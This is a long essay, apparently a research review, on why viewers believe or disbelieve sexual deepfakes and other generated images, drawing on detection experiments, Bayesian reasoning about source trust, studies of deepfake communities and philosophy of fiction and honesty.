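The experiments also give some evidence on whether people who feel confident about spotting fakes are better at it, which surveys leave open. Kim and Kim found that more confident participants scored higher, with a correlation of about 0.4 among those using phones. Postiglione and colleagues found no relationship. The timing of the question may explain the difference. Kim and Kim's participants rated their ability after judging 20 portraits, when they had some idea of how hard they had found it. Postiglione and colleagues asked beforehand, as surveys do.

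### What happens when people copy and re-share images

Nearly all these tests use clean files. Images people see online have often passed through several apps that each compress them, and some are photographs of a screen. Compression blurs the fine details, such as skin texture, that help viewers most.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, measured how re-sharing and re-photographing images affects people's ability to tell generated images from real ones. They sent images two to six times through services such as WhatsApp, Telegram, X and Tinder. They also scanned or photographed printed images, and photographed others displayed on a screen or projected on a wall. Then 192 people judged original, re-shared and re-photographed images on a large, high-resolution display with no time limit. One group saw scenes of everyday life, and the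 other saw scenes typical of the news, such as wars, disasters and political events.

| Images | Right on genuine | Right on generated | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes, original files | 81.7% | 64.9% | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Everyday scenes, re-shared | 71.6% | 46.9% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Everyday scenes, scanned or re-photographed | 83.5% | 42.0% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| News scenes, original files | 84.2% | 46.2% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
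| News scenes, re-shared | 79.1% | 23.3% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| News scenes, scanned or re-photographed | 65.2% | 29.2% | −0.2 | 0.5 |

Overall accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points after images were re-shared, and by about the same amount after they were scanned or re-photographed. The last two columns, calculated from the percentages, show that the two kinds of damage had different effects on everyday scenes. Re-sharing mainly made it harder to tell real images from generated ones. Re-photographing did this less, but it also made people more likely to answer "real", perhaps because glare and faded colours look like signs of a camera. With re-shared news scenes, people could hardly tell the difference and judged more than three quarters of the generated images to be real.

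The participants didn't know that they leaned this way. When Li and colleagues asked them at the end which answer they tended to give when they couldn't decide, 70% of the everyday group and 89% of the news group said "AI". Yet the news group had called most of the generated images real. People who think of themselves as suspicious may still accept most of the fakes they see, because they apply their suspicion only when an image makes them doubt it.

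Participants did better in a second round, after seeing a few example images. Their accuracy rose from 42.1% to 55.9% on generated images and from 77.5% to 81.9% on genuine ones. The study used 240 test images, just enough for one set per group, so participants seem to have judged the same images in both rounds. Some of the improvement could therefore come from seeing them again.

The person who makes a sexual deepfake sees the clean file, while people who receive it later may get a compressed copy or a photo of somebody's phone screen. Copying removes evidence of the image's origin, and often the caption or watermark. The people who know least about where an image came from are therefore likely to see the lowest-quality copy.

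### Genuine faces that people call fake

*Too beautiful to be fake* (Makowski, Te and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that used only photographs of real people. Participants first rated 109 faces for attractiveness, beauty, trustworthiness and familiarity. The researchers then told them, falsely, that about half of the faces were AI-generated, and showed them each face again for half a second. The 145 participants included in the analysis, out of 150 recruited, judged 44% of the faces to be fake, often with high confidence.

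The experiment included no generated images, so it can't measure how well people tell them from real ones. It measures only how often people call genuine faces fake, and a single sentence of instruction raised this to close to half. The researchers accept that participants may partly have been going along with what they were told, though nothing suggests that they deliberately evened out their answers as the test went on. Pavão's participants also called 44% of the genuine photographs AI. People who expect fakes but can't see a difference apparently label images fake at about the rate they expect.

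The attractiveness of a face slightly affected whether participants judged it to be real. For this analysis, the researchers used only faces of the sex each participant was attracted to. Men were more likely to call a face real the more attractive they found it. Women judged the most and least attractive faces to be real more often than those in between. The ratings in the statistical model explained only about 2% of the variation in answers.

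This finding is evidence against the worry that viewers will doubt genuine pornography because the performers look too perfect. However, Makowski and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people judged artificial faces less real the more attractive they were. The two findings may be compatible, because unnatural smoothness could make a generated face both prettier and less believable, while an attractive face in an ordinary photograph holds the viewer's interest. The researchers favour a similar explanation, in which a moderate emotional reaction makes an image seem more real, but an overwhelming one leads people to protect themselves by deciding that it can't be real.

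### How far this carries over to sexual images

Hardly any of this research uses sexual images, and direct tests of accuracy on them are rare, if there are any. Li and colleagues used an automatic filter to remove sexual images from their generated news scenes. Marini and colleagues did use sexual images. According to PsyPost's *Real or AI*, participants in their first study said whether they believed each one was a real photograph or AI-generated. The pictures showed the model's whole face against a neutral background. But researchers can study how participants' beliefs about an image affect arousal without knowing how often those beliefs are correct.

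Results from non-sexual pictures probably apply best to still sexual images of invented adults, since the viewer's task is much the same. Even for these, it is unclear whether sexual images would be easier or harder to recognise as generated. Kamali, Nakamura and their co-authors found that people recognised 77.2% of generated pictures showing one person's whole body and 72.7% of close-up portraits, so a visible body may help a little. But before their training, the analysts scored lower on full-body images (64.6%) than on portraits (69.3%). Sexual images tend to contain few of the objects and little of the writing in which generators make mistakes, but they show a lot of skin, which gives viewers more texture to judge by.

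The existing tests are a poor guide to how well people detect nudified images. Nearly all the still-image tests used pictures that were either photographs or entirely generated. A nudified image can have a real face, room and lighting, so a viewer who checks those will find nothing wrong. The video experiments on face swaps come closest, but they put a false face on a real body, so they don't show how well people would notice a false body under a real face.

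Strong feelings could also change how people answer. Makowski and colleagues cite research in which participants were more likely to judge an image real when they reported stronger emotional arousal. If sexual arousal has the same effect, viewers of pornography would judge more images real than these experiments suggest. The same researchers expect overwhelming emotion to produce disbelief, and someone who comes across a sexual deepfake of a friend or of themselves may be overwhelmed in this way. These are guesses about bias, and neither effect would make people better at telling generated images from real ones.

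The tests of still images also left out teenagers, or didn't record who took part. Kim and Kim analysed only adults aged 20 to 69. Their youngest participants did best, but people in their twenties and thirties scored almost the same, so there is little reason to assume that teenagers would do better still. Teenagers who see this material on a phone may do a little worse, since participants using phones scored nearly four points lower than those using computers.

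Despite these gaps, the figures limit how much of viewers' disbelief can come from inspecting the picture. Adults who knew that some of the portraits were fake still accepted about 15% of the generated ones as real. They accepted about half of Pavão's hand-picked pictures and slightly more than half of the re-shared everyday scenes. If almost everyone disbelieves a sexual deepfake of a famous actress, either such images are much easier to recognise than the ones in these tests, or people mostly rely on what they know about her and where the picture appeared. When the person pictured is an invented stranger, viewers probably make mistakes at least as often as the participants in these experiments did.

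## Source and setting: how viewers judge before they look closely

Before they look closely at a sexual deepfake, viewers often know where it came from and something about the person it shows. Philosophers disagree about how well this kind of knowledge can protect people once video is easy to fake.

### The source as part of the evidence

In *Video on demand* (2021), the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris argues that a video's value as evidence depends on its source as well as its content. An audience may doubt very realistic footage from a dubious source and accept poor footage from a source it trusts. Even if a realistic video always gives some evidence that the event happened, what the viewer already knows can immediately outweigh it.

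In a later essay, *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, Harris compares video to testimony. A statement is strong evidence when the speaker is honest and knows the subject, but weak when we know nothing about the speaker. Likewise, a clip from an anonymous account is weak evidence, however real it looks, unless a reputable source vouches for it. Harris adds that this was already true before deepfakes, because people could always mislead with lookalikes, altered playback speed or a false description of the scene.

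This is mainly an argument about what viewers ought to believe, and Harris accepts that they can trust the wrong source. Hackers can also take over a trusted one, as they did in July 2020, when they used the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and more than 100 other prominent users to promote a bitcoin scam. Harris thinks the risk is manageable because breaking into a trusted channel is much harder than making a fake. That is less reassuring for sexual deepfakes, where the trusted source may be a friend in a group chat who believes the story and passes it on.

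### Rini's backstop and Habgood-Coote's reply

Regina Rini, also a philosopher, is more worried. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), Rini argues that recordings act as a backstop for testimony in two ways. The first is "acute correction", in which a recording exposes a false statement. In 1974, after months of denials, President Richard Nixon handed over a tape of himself ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's Watergate inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. The second is "passive regulation", in which people speak more carefully about public events because they know somebody may have recorded what happened.

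Rini mainly fears that people will stop believing genuine recordings. She imagines a series of public disputes in which a politician dismisses a damaging tape as a deepfake and nobody can settle the matter. After enough of these "backstop crises", a recording would be no better evidence than a painting, which is only as reliable as its maker's reputation. Recordings could then no longer serve as an independent check on what people say.

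An obvious objection is that people have known for decades that photographs can be altered, and they still trust many of them. According to Hyska's *The politics of past and future*, part of Rini's answer is that a video of the same scene could expose an altered photograph, because until recently a convincing fake video took a great deal of money and skill. Rini also points out that a second recording used to be good support for a disputed first one, but someone with deepfake software can now make another.

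Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, replies that people have always relied on both the camera and a social practice in which photographers, editors and publishers follow rules and punish those who break them. Newspapers in the late nineteenth century routinely altered their photographs by hand, and in the 1920s a New York tabloid printed staged composites of current events, often sexualised pictures of women. News photographs became trustworthy largely because photographers built a professional identity around not faking them. On this view, deceptive deepfakes make an already imperfect practice less reliable, but they don't turn video into a different kind of evidence.

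Harris and Rini both describe a world in which viewers trust a video about as far as they trust its source. Harris thinks people can manage in that world, while Rini regards it as a loss and warns against it. Habgood-Coote notes that, in Rini's view, anyone who recommends ranking videos by source has already conceded her point. But he doubts that testimony needs an independent check, since people can compare several accounts.

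Neither kind of protection helps much with a sexual image of a private person. Rini says the backstop may cover only public events, because most people don't expect anyone to be recording them at home. A sexual scene will seldom have a second recording, or a witness willing to discuss it. The professional rules that Habgood-Coote describes don't apply in a group chat. This leaves the viewer with only the sender's word.

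Hyska's argument helps explain why that word can influence viewers more than it should. She uses the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between showing and telling. When I show you something, I expect the evidence to convince you whether or not you trust me. A drawing can't do this, because I could have drawn anything. Once people believe that anyone can fabricate a realistic video, sending one becomes more like telling. But a recipient who still thinks video is hard to fake will feel that the sender has shown them what happened.

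### How communities label their fakes

Viewers have little reason to wonder whether a video is genuine on a site devoted to fakes. In *Reading out of context*, Popova studied two communities that formed after the original deepfake forum closed. One had its own site, which held about 2,000 videos at the time and had the word "deepfakes" in its address, logo and banner. Tags named the celebrity, and about a quarter of the videos also had a tag or note naming the performer whose body appeared. Some of the most active makers put a watermark containing the word "fake" in their videos.

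The other community talked on a discussion forum but stored its videos on a general pornography site, where strangers could come across them. Many titles on the forum gave only the celebrity's name, while titles on the outside site more often put "Not" in front of it. Popova concludes that members were trying to stop outsiders from misreading the videos, though watermarks may also have been a way to claim credit. The attempt to contain the videos did not fully work, since one deepfake had reached the outside site's front page.

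The few comments viewers left also suggest that they knew the videos were synthetic. Most either asked for more videos or judged the maker's technical skill. This is thin evidence, because even the most discussed videos had fewer than 30 comments.

Makers had selfish reasons for labelling too. Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, analysed the dedicated site's forum from February 2018 to August 2021. Members advised one another to add disclaimer watermarks so that nobody could accuse them of spreading disinformation. Whenever they discussed using deepfakes for fraud or deception, they opposed it, partly on ethical grounds and partly because they feared stricter laws. But the researchers could read only public posts, where anyone planning to deceive people had good reason not to say so.

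The site enforced its other rules poorly. It allowed videos only of celebrities with large followings, set at more than 100,000 on most social networks. Han, Li and colleagues (2024) looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often in the roughly 43,000 videos the site held by November 2023, and found that 271 of them (14%) fell far short. They could find no online presence for 29 people. Two users had posted more than 300 videos of 38 newscasters with little or no following.

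Once a video leaves the site, it is more likely to be taken as genuine if it shows one of these people than if it shows a celebrity. On the site, the banner marks it as fake whoever it shows. If someone saves it and shares it without a watermark, viewers who recognise a film star still have reasons to doubt it, but those who recognise a local newsreader may have none.

That site has since closed. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) studied two general-purpose forums where some users ask for images of particular people and others make them and post the results. Between June and November 2025, the researchers collected 282,154 comments from one forum and 78,308 posts and comments from the other. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes a similar setting, where people post public requests and deepfakes target women about nine times out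 of ten. Anyone who reads the request knows that the image is synthetic, but someone who sees only a saved copy doesn't have that context.

Popova gives an example from ordinary pornography. After someone reposted a clip from a website built around a staged fantasy to a general video site, viewers there began to speculate about whether it was authentic. Some people have similarly taken reposted deepfakes as genuine.

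### Famous people and improbable scenes

Viewers have a reason to doubt a sexual video of a famous person even after it has been reposted. Habgood-Coote discusses a form of reasoning, described by the philosopher Sandy Goldberg, in which people reject a claim because they would already have heard about it if it were true. This reasoning relies on news and gossip to spread important information. A genuine pornographic film of a leading actress would be widely reported, so the absence of reports is evidence that the film is fake. The same reasoning fails for a classmate or a colleague, because no newspaper would report the recording and a group chat may be the first place where anyone hears of it.

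The scene can also be hard to believe. Popova found that makers mostly used mainstream commercial pornography for their face swaps and usually kept the original soundtrack, so the celebrity appears to perform in a professional production with another woman's voice.

The private photographs that hackers stole from celebrities' online accounts in 2014 looked like pictures people take for themselves at home, and the public generally regarded them as authentic. Fame therefore doesn't make every sexual image of a celebrity implausible, and a viewer who remembers the thefts may find a claim that an image was "leaked" believable.

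An image can also contain signs that it has been shared before. *SynCred-Bench* (2026), a test of AI-made visual misinformation, compared the same kinds of fake in different forms. AI models detected about 11 percentage points fewer of the fakes that looked like screenshots, while lower image quality in general made almost no difference. The models seem to have treated signs of ordinary reposting as evidence of an ordinary origin, and people may do the same.

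Copying also made participants in Li and colleagues' study less sure of their answers. They were somewhat or very certain of 51.8% of their answers about original images, but only 38.3% for re-shared images and 22.7% for scanned or re-photographed ones. Viewers have more reason to rely on the sender when they can learn less from the picture itself.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how setting and appearance combine. It is easiest to use with odds. If a viewer thinks there is an 80% chance that an image is real, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4. The rule is:

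new odds = old odds × (chance of this appearance if real ÷ chance of this appearance if fake)

The old odds express the viewer's prior, which is how likely they thought the image was to be genuine before looking closely. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a real image looks genuine to the viewer 90% of the time and a fake 50% of the time. Looking genuine then multiplies the odds that an image is real by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, and looking fake multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2.

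On a site for fakes, the viewer might start with a prior of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99.

- If the image looks genuine, the odds become 1.8 to 99, and belief rises to 1.8%.
- If it looks fake, the odds become 0.2 to 99, and belief falls to 0.2%.

Half of all fakes look genuine and half don't, so belief in a fake averages (1.8% + 0.2%) ÷ 2, or about 1%.

Now suppose the same viewer gets the image in a private chat, from someone who calls it a leak, and starts out thinking there is an 80% chance that it is genuine.

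- If the image looks genuine, the odds become 4 × 1.8 = 7.2, and belief rises to 87.8%.
- If it looks fake, the odds become 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and belief falls to 44.4%.

Average belief in a fake is now (87.8% + 44.4%) ÷ 2, or about 66%. For a real image, the average is 0.9 × 87.8% + 0.1 × 44.4%, or 83.5%. Belief in a fake is 66 times as high in the chat, even though the fakes and the viewer's eyesight are the same in both places.

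Suppose generators improve until fakes look genuine 90% of the time, as real images do. Each appearance is then as likely for a fake as for a real image, so both multipliers equal 1 and looking at the picture doesn't change belief. On the site, belief stays at 1%. In the chat, belief in a fake rises from 66% to 80%, and belief in a real image falls from 83.5% to 80%. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), the philosopher Don Fallis said that at this limit videos and photographs would be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing".

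With perfect realism, then, this viewer would believe each image exactly as much as before looking at it, rather than believing every fake. How much this raises belief in a fake depends on the prior. With these figures, the rise would be about 2 percentage points for a prior of 20%, about 10 for 50%, and 14 for 80%.

The table keeps the chat's 80% prior but replaces the invented rates with measured ones from three tests of still images. The human judges in *SynCred-Bench* caught 60.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 35.8% of the real images. The portrait test was the easiest of the three compared in the previous section, and Pavão's test was the hardest.

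| Rates used | Real images that look genuine | Fakes that look genuine | Average belief in a fake | Average belief in a real image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 50% | 66.1% | 83.5% |
| Portraits from 2025 | 85.7% | 15.3% | 48.8% | 87.8% |
| SynCred-Bench | 64.2% | 39.8% | 76.8% | 80.8% |
| Pavão's hand-picked pictures | 55.8% | 48.2% | 79.7% | 80.1% |
| Limiting case | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

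With Pavão's pictures, the viewer is already so close to the limit that better generators could add almost nothing. Even with the portraits, which people were good at recognising, belief in a fake averages nearly 50% in the chat. On the site for fakes, it stays at about 1% with every set of rates. None of these tests used sexual images, so the rows show only a range of possible results, and we don't know which one applies to them.

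An official label or a provenance mark, which records where a file came from, would also affect whether viewers initially expect the file to be genuine, but only if they saw and trusted it.

### Where real viewers depart from the model

The viewer in the example knows exactly how often fakes look genuine, but real viewers learn this late, if at all. Suppose 90% of fakes now look genuine and the viewer still assumes 50%. In the chat, belief in a fake would then average 83.5%, which is higher than the prior, because the viewer treats a realistic appearance as evidence when it no longer is. On the site, it would rise only to 1.6%. Belief in fakes could therefore overshoot for a while after generators improve, mainly where people already trust the source.

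The setting also affects what people notice in an image, but the model treats the setting and the look of the image as separate. Harris warns that an audience that wrongly trusts a source may overlook even obvious signs of manipulation, especially if it wants the content to be true. Suppose trust made viewers in the chat miss enough flaws that fakes looked genuine 70% of the time. If the viewers didn't realise this, their average belief in a fake would rise from 66% to about 75% without any change in the images. On a site for fakes, people may be quicker to see flaws because they expect them.

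People's wishes seem to affect what they believe. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that when artworks had no labels, people tended to credit the ones they liked to human artists, whether or not a human had made them. The study could not show whether liking a work made people think it was human or the other way round, and art is very different from sexual imagery. But if liking does influence the judgement, viewers may be inclined to think that an invented person they find attractive is real.

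Loyalty to the person shown can lead viewers to reject a video. Li and Pang (2025), in *This is a deepfake*, describe how a video of a celebrity caused a scandal among fans of Thai television dramas about love between women. Some fans made parody deepfakes to make others less inclined to believe the video, by reminding them how easily someone could have faked it. Rini expects the same partisanship in politics, with people accepting or rejecting a disputed recording depending on whether they like the politician.

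A prior of 80% is accurate only if four out of five images that arrive in this way, with this description, are genuine. A viewer who bases the prior on a liar's description can do the arithmetic correctly and still believe a fake.

Many viewers also have no clear setting by which to judge an image. Pavão points out that people pay less attention to images in everyday life than in experiments, and someone scrolling through a feed may not notice which account posted a picture. If the picture shows an invented stranger, a sensible first estimate of the chance that it is genuine would be the share of such pictures in the feed that are genuine, but the viewer has no way of knowing that share.

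## Fiction habits: make-believe and suspended disbelief

People who watch a crime film don't think the actor playing the victim has died, however convincing the wound looks. If viewers approach synthetic sexual media in the same way, better generators will not make them think it is genuine. But pornography is unusual as fiction, because much of what an ordinary pornographic film shows really happened.

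### Props and transparent photographs

The philosopher Kendall Walton explains fiction by comparing it with children's games. If children in a wood agree that every tree stump is a bear, the stumps become what Walton calls props, things that determine what the players are to imagine. A child who sees two stumps imagines two bears, and a stump hidden in the undergrowth counts as a bear that nobody has noticed yet. None of the children believes there are bears in the wood. In *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), Walton treats novels, films and paintings as props in games of this kind.

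A prop does not have to look like the thing it stands for. The philosopher Stacie Friend notes that on Walton's account, even rocks or clouds can be props if a social practice gives them that role. Pictures invite imagining by definition. To see a ship in a painting, a viewer has to imagine that looking at the painting is looking at a ship, and the same is true of photographs.

Walton's earlier paper *Transparent Pictures* (1984) seems to count against this. It argues that photographs are transparent, so that when we look at a photograph of a dead relative, we literally see that relative, much as we see somebody in a mirror. *Photographs Are Not Transparent* rejects this conclusion but describes one of his reasons for it, which is that a photograph depends on the scene. If the relative had been smiling, the photograph would have shown a smile. A painting would have shown one only if the painter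 had noticed the smile and decided to include it. Philosophers still disagree about whether this counts as literally seeing someone, and *Seeing Through Photographs* (2021) defends Walton's view.

The two ideas are compatible, since a film can show us a real actor and also prompt us to imagine a murderer. Matthew Crippen, in *Conceptual and Moral Ambiguities of Deepfakes*, describes an experiment that illustrates both. People looked at two paintings of Jesus and at stills from two films in which different actors played him. They readily said that the paintings showed Jesus, although the two men looked different. When asked about the stills, they mostly tried to name the actors, while recognising the part that each was playing.

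By Walton's test of dependence, someone watching a face-swapped sexual deepfake sees the performer's body, because the footage depends on what she did. But the video would look the same whatever the famous woman whose face covers hers had been doing, so the viewer doesn't see that woman's actions. Crippen calls deepfakes "partially transparent", because their makers build them from real recordings and viewers bring to them the trust they have in photographs.

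### Suspending disbelief

In 1817 the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge wrote of a "willing suspension of disbelief for the moment, which constitutes poetic faith". He had hoped readers would respond this way to his poems about supernatural events. People now use the phrase for the enjoyment of fiction in general, and it suggests that an audience stops disbelieving the story until it ends.

On Walton's account, the phrase "suspended disbelief" is misleading, because someone can imagine a monster while disbelieving in it. Audiences also behave as though they still disbelieve, since otherwise some of them would run out of the cinema or call the police. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Fiction* reports a similar argument from another philosopher, Colin Radford, who adds that people enjoy being frightened or saddened by a story but would not enjoy it if the events were real.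 They must therefore remain aware that the events are invented, even while the story moves them.

Which of these descriptions is right affects what we should expect from more realistic deepfakes. If viewers have to suspend their disbelief, greater realism might make it easier for them to do so and harder to start disbelieving again. If they keep disbelieving while they imagine, greater realism makes the deepfake a more vivid prop for their imagination without changing what they believe.

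### The case that pornography is fiction

In *Must Pornography Be Passed Over in Silence?*, the philosophers Barbero and Voltolini (2025) argue that pornography is basically fiction. The actors play people in a made-up situation, and what the film shows is true first of all in the story. They are replying to feminist philosophers who hold that pornography in which men dominate women spreads false beliefs about what women want. They answer that audiences usually know they are watching fiction, and that what is true in a story is not automatically true outside it.

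An obvious objection to treating pornographic films as fiction is that the sex is real. Barbero and Voltolini reply, following the philosopher J. L. Austin, that something can be true both in a fiction and in reality. In Alessandro Manzoni's historical novel *The Betrothed*, Lake Como has a branch that stretches south, as the real lake does. Similarly, the characters in a pornographic film have sex in the story and the actors really do have sex, but the characters' feelings for each other may exist only in the story.

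The comparison is a good one, but it also shows that an audience learns little from the label "fiction" about which parts of a work are true. Readers of a historical novel can't tell from the text alone which details the author invented. They need to know some history or trust the author's preface. Someone who knows only that a video is pornography, and therefore fiction, knows even less about which parts of it really happened.

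Liao and Protasi (2013), in *The Fictional Character of Pornography*, also call pornography fiction, but in Walton's sense of any representation that prompts imaginings. This includes documentaries as well as invented stories, and they say they are not claiming that most pornography is fictional in the everyday sense. They start from a difference between sexual desire and appetites such as hunger. A picture of a cake will not make anyone less hungry, but a picture can help to satisfy sexual desire. They think this is because sexual desire involves the imagination. A man watching a pornographic film may imagine that he is with someone, or that other people are together, and the film is a prop in his game of make-believe.

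This is a plausible account of what viewers do, but it doesn't explain why they would disbelieve anything. A man who thinks he is watching a real stolen recording can imagine himself in the room just as easily as a man who knows it is a deepfake. So evidence that people use sexual images as prompts for fantasy doesn't show that they think the images are invented. To explain disbelief, we need Barbero and Voltolini's narrower sense of fiction, in which the audience knows that somebody made the story up.

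### Viewers who want the bodies to be real

Taylor (2022), in *I've got to put one side aside if I want to*, asked viewers of ordinary pornography which parts of it they thought were real. The 30 men, aged 18 to 71, had volunteered after reading an article on a New Zealand news site about the research. Those whom Taylor quotes largely assumed that the situations were contrived, and one said that 99% of what he watched was staged or acted. Many were much less willing to accept faked pleasure. One man stopped watching if a performer seemed to be going through the motions. Another disliked still pictures because he could seldom tell what the person was feeling.

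Taylor compares these viewers to fans of professional wrestling, who know the rivalries are scripted but watch for the moments when someone might really have been hit. In Walton's terms, the men used the story as a prop, but they also wanted to see through the film to something that had happened to a real body.

Two of the men described something close to what Coleridge meant. One kept the thought "this isn't real" in the back of his mind and said he could "suspend that disbelief", because dwelling on it would be off-putting and make him feel duped. The other had corresponded with performers and knew that a 20-minute scene could take all day to film. He said he had to put this knowledge aside to enjoy the result. Neither man forgot what he knew, so Walton's account seems to fit them better than Coleridge's phrase.

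But it does not fit perfectly. The children in the wood can say that the bears are only stumps and keep playing. These men found that the equivalent thought spoiled their enjoyment, which suggests that they wanted the pleasure they saw to be genuine and preferred not to think about whether it was. People in that position might be ready to believe a convincing fake. Other men were less concerned. One assumed none of it was real and said that "the reality is not the enjoyable part of it for me".

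Interviews with thirty volunteers can't show how common each attitude is. Taylor also warns that men looking back in an interview may present themselves as more sceptical than they were while watching, partly to avoid seeming duped.

Easterbrook-Smith (2025), in *Pornographic aura, AI and the value of authenticity*, argues that this interest in real bodies will limit the appeal of generated pornography. The argument draws on the critic Walter Benjamin's idea of "aura", the special quality an original artwork has because it exists in one place and has its own history. In Easterbrook-Smith's view, a filmed scene has a similar quality because it records particular people on a particular day. Viewers can study it for signs that the performers are enjoying themselves, and doing so is part of the pleasure. A generated scene combines patterns from thousands of recordings and doesn't record any event,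 so viewers have nothing to find out.

Easterbrook-Smith allows that if performers sold generated videos of themselves, the videos would hold some of the interest of genuine recordings, because viewers could compare them with real footage of the same people.

The argument is a prediction about generated people who don't resemble anyone in particular, based on earlier research about what viewers value. Demand for sexual deepfakes suggests that many people will accept material that doesn't record a real event. Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, thinks it plausible that viewers can be aroused by a deepfake without believing that the person did what it shows. Animated pornography also has a large audience, and nobody thinks it records real events.

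A more important limit of the argument here is that an interest in real bodies gives people a reason to avoid material they know is synthetic, but doesn't help them recognise it. Easterbrook-Smith says that the viewer's detective work stops once it is clear that a scene is generated. If this never becomes clear, the viewer can go on looking for signs of real pleasure in a person who doesn't exist.

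### What these habits do when the image is synthetic

Experienced viewers of pornography have learned to assume that the story is made up but that the footage shows real people and real acts. With ordinary pornography, this is usually correct. The habit is supposed to keep viewers from taking something made up as genuine, but with synthetic sexual media it can lead them to do exactly that, because the footage is made up too.

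Suppose someone watches a realistic generated pornographic video in which an invented woman plays a character who has called a plumber. The viewer will not believe that the man is really a plumber, but will probably assume that two performers were filmed in a studio, because such films have always been made that way. With a face swap of a famous actress, the same habit would lead the viewer to conclude that she had acted in a pornographic film. Knowing that pornographic films have made-up plots would not be enough to reject this conclusion. Viewers who do reject it know something about her or about where the video came from.

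Audiences can make a similar mistake about other kinds of film. *Rogue One*, a *Star Wars* film released in 2016, appears to include the actor Peter Cushing, who died in 1994. The studio filmed another actor and digitally gave him Cushing's likeness. The film had no notice explaining this, and Flattery and Miller (2024), in *Deepfakes and Dishonesty*, think some viewers probably assumed Cushing had been alive to play the part. Viewers knew the story was invented, but knowing this did not correct a false belief about who had been filmed.

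### Fan fiction about real people

Viewers on a deepfake site know that the person shown was not there. Popova, who studied two deepfake communities and showed how they label their videos, compares these communities with the writers and readers of fan fiction about real people. This amateur fiction is often sexual and is about actors, musicians and other celebrities. Its writers rearrange what the public knows about someone into many stories, some of which contradict one another. They judge a detail less by whether it is true than by whether it fits the community's version of the celebrity. Many say that they keep this version separate in their minds from the private person.

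The comparison is most persuasive as a description of what members of both communities understand. Fan fiction carries tags, authors' notes and disclaimers saying that the events never took place. Some disclaimers ask readers to leave if they arrived by searching for their own name or the name of someone they know. A deepfake site has its banner, tags and watermarks. Newcomers to either community learn the conventions from these notices, and regular members no longer need to be told. Popova suggests that a deepfake creates a new character, who has the celebrity's face and the performer's voice but is neither of them. If so, members are playing make-believe with this character and have no more reason to believe the scene than readers have to believe a story.

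In *Deepfake pornography as a male gaze on fan culture*, Suvorova (2022) treats sexual deepfakes as a type of fan fiction. Both began in online communities where amateurs shared techniques and taught beginners, and both let fans put a famous person into situations they chose. Suvorova also notes that women write most fan fiction, for other women and about men, while men make most sexual deepfakes, for other men and about women.

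Popova distinguishes deepfakes from fan works. Fan fiction can describe a character's personality and inner life, which the deepfakes in the study ignored. Fans also make composite still pictures using actors' faces, often adding costumes, injuries or backgrounds from a film so that the picture shows the character the actor played. Most deepfakes have no such fictional layer and show the actress under her own name.

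The comparison becomes much weaker once a work leaves its community. Popova accepts that people are unlikely to mistake written fan fiction for a factual account, and a reader who finds it without its disclaimer can usually still tell that it is a story. It may describe what a singer was thinking while alone in a room, for example, which no witness could have known. A video without its banner and watermark may contain no such clue, so deepfake communities depend on their labels more than fan fiction communities do.

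The person shown is also real. Barbero and Voltolini suggest that pornographic works are ultimately about fictional characters, so there is no point in worrying about the characters' rights. Even if that holds when actors have agreed to play the characters, it doesn't apply to a sexual deepfake, which people watch because it looks like a particular woman. Fans who write fiction about real people also have trouble keeping the character separate from the person. Popova found in earlier research that this separation can break down when a celebrity is caught up in a serious scandal, because what the person did then affects what fans are willing to write.

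Actors in a pornographic film can agree to have their bodies used as props in other people's make-believe, but the woman in a sexual deepfake has had no such choice. Celebrities don't agree to appear in fan fiction either, so calling deepfakes a form of fan fiction doesn't answer this objection. Popova leaves open whether the people shown may rightly regard the videos as a violation, because the study was about what the videos mean to those who make and watch them.

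Crippen doubts that the lack of consent fully explains why people object more to deepfakes than to other sexual pictures of public figures. Artists have painted or sculpted several heads of government naked, working from photographs and without asking permission, and most people took the results as political comment. Crippen thinks photorealistic deepfakes of the same poses would have caused much more anger because people would experience them as partly transparent. That case is hypothetical, but the judgement fits the difference between written fan fiction, which readers treat as its author's invention, and deepfakes, which look like camera recordings.

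Finally, people who know nothing about the game, such as her colleagues and relatives, can recognise her. The shared understanding that Popova describes explains why members of the community disbelieve the videos, but it doesn't protect her from what everyone else may think.

### When showing a fiction becomes deception

The file can stay the same as it passes from members to outsiders, so the difference between fiction and deception must lie in how people show it. In Flattery and Miller's theory of honesty, people act dishonestly when they intentionally distort the facts, as they understand them, in a context they take to be factual. A context is factual if the person thinks that the facts matter there and that many people will expect to be given them. Historical novelists are not dishonest when they describe events that never happened, because they can reasonably expect readers to know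 what kind of book they are reading.

Flattery and Miller apply this to an invented example. Chuck takes a pornographic film in which Amy and Bob agreed to appear, and replaces Amy's face with that of Dana, a public figure. He posts the video on a general discussion forum, partly hoping that some people will think it is authentic. Ed sees it there and shares a link on social media.

Chuck misrepresents more than what Dana did. The video also gives a false impression of her body and suggests that she was filmed with her knowledge and consent. It misrepresents Bob too, who did appear in the film but never met her. A viewer who takes such a face swap as genuine may therefore believe, without having thought about it, that the woman consented to being filmed.

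The table shows how Flattery and Miller judge several versions of the story. The last column, added here, gives the likely effect on viewers if the video has no obvious flaws.

| What happens | Is it dishonest? | Might viewers take it as genuine? |
|---|---|---|
| Chuck posts the video on a general forum, hoping that some people will believe it | Yes, in the same way as a lie | Yes |
| Chuck posts it there without caring whether anyone believes it | Yes, as a kind of "bullshit", meaning indifference to the truth | Yes |
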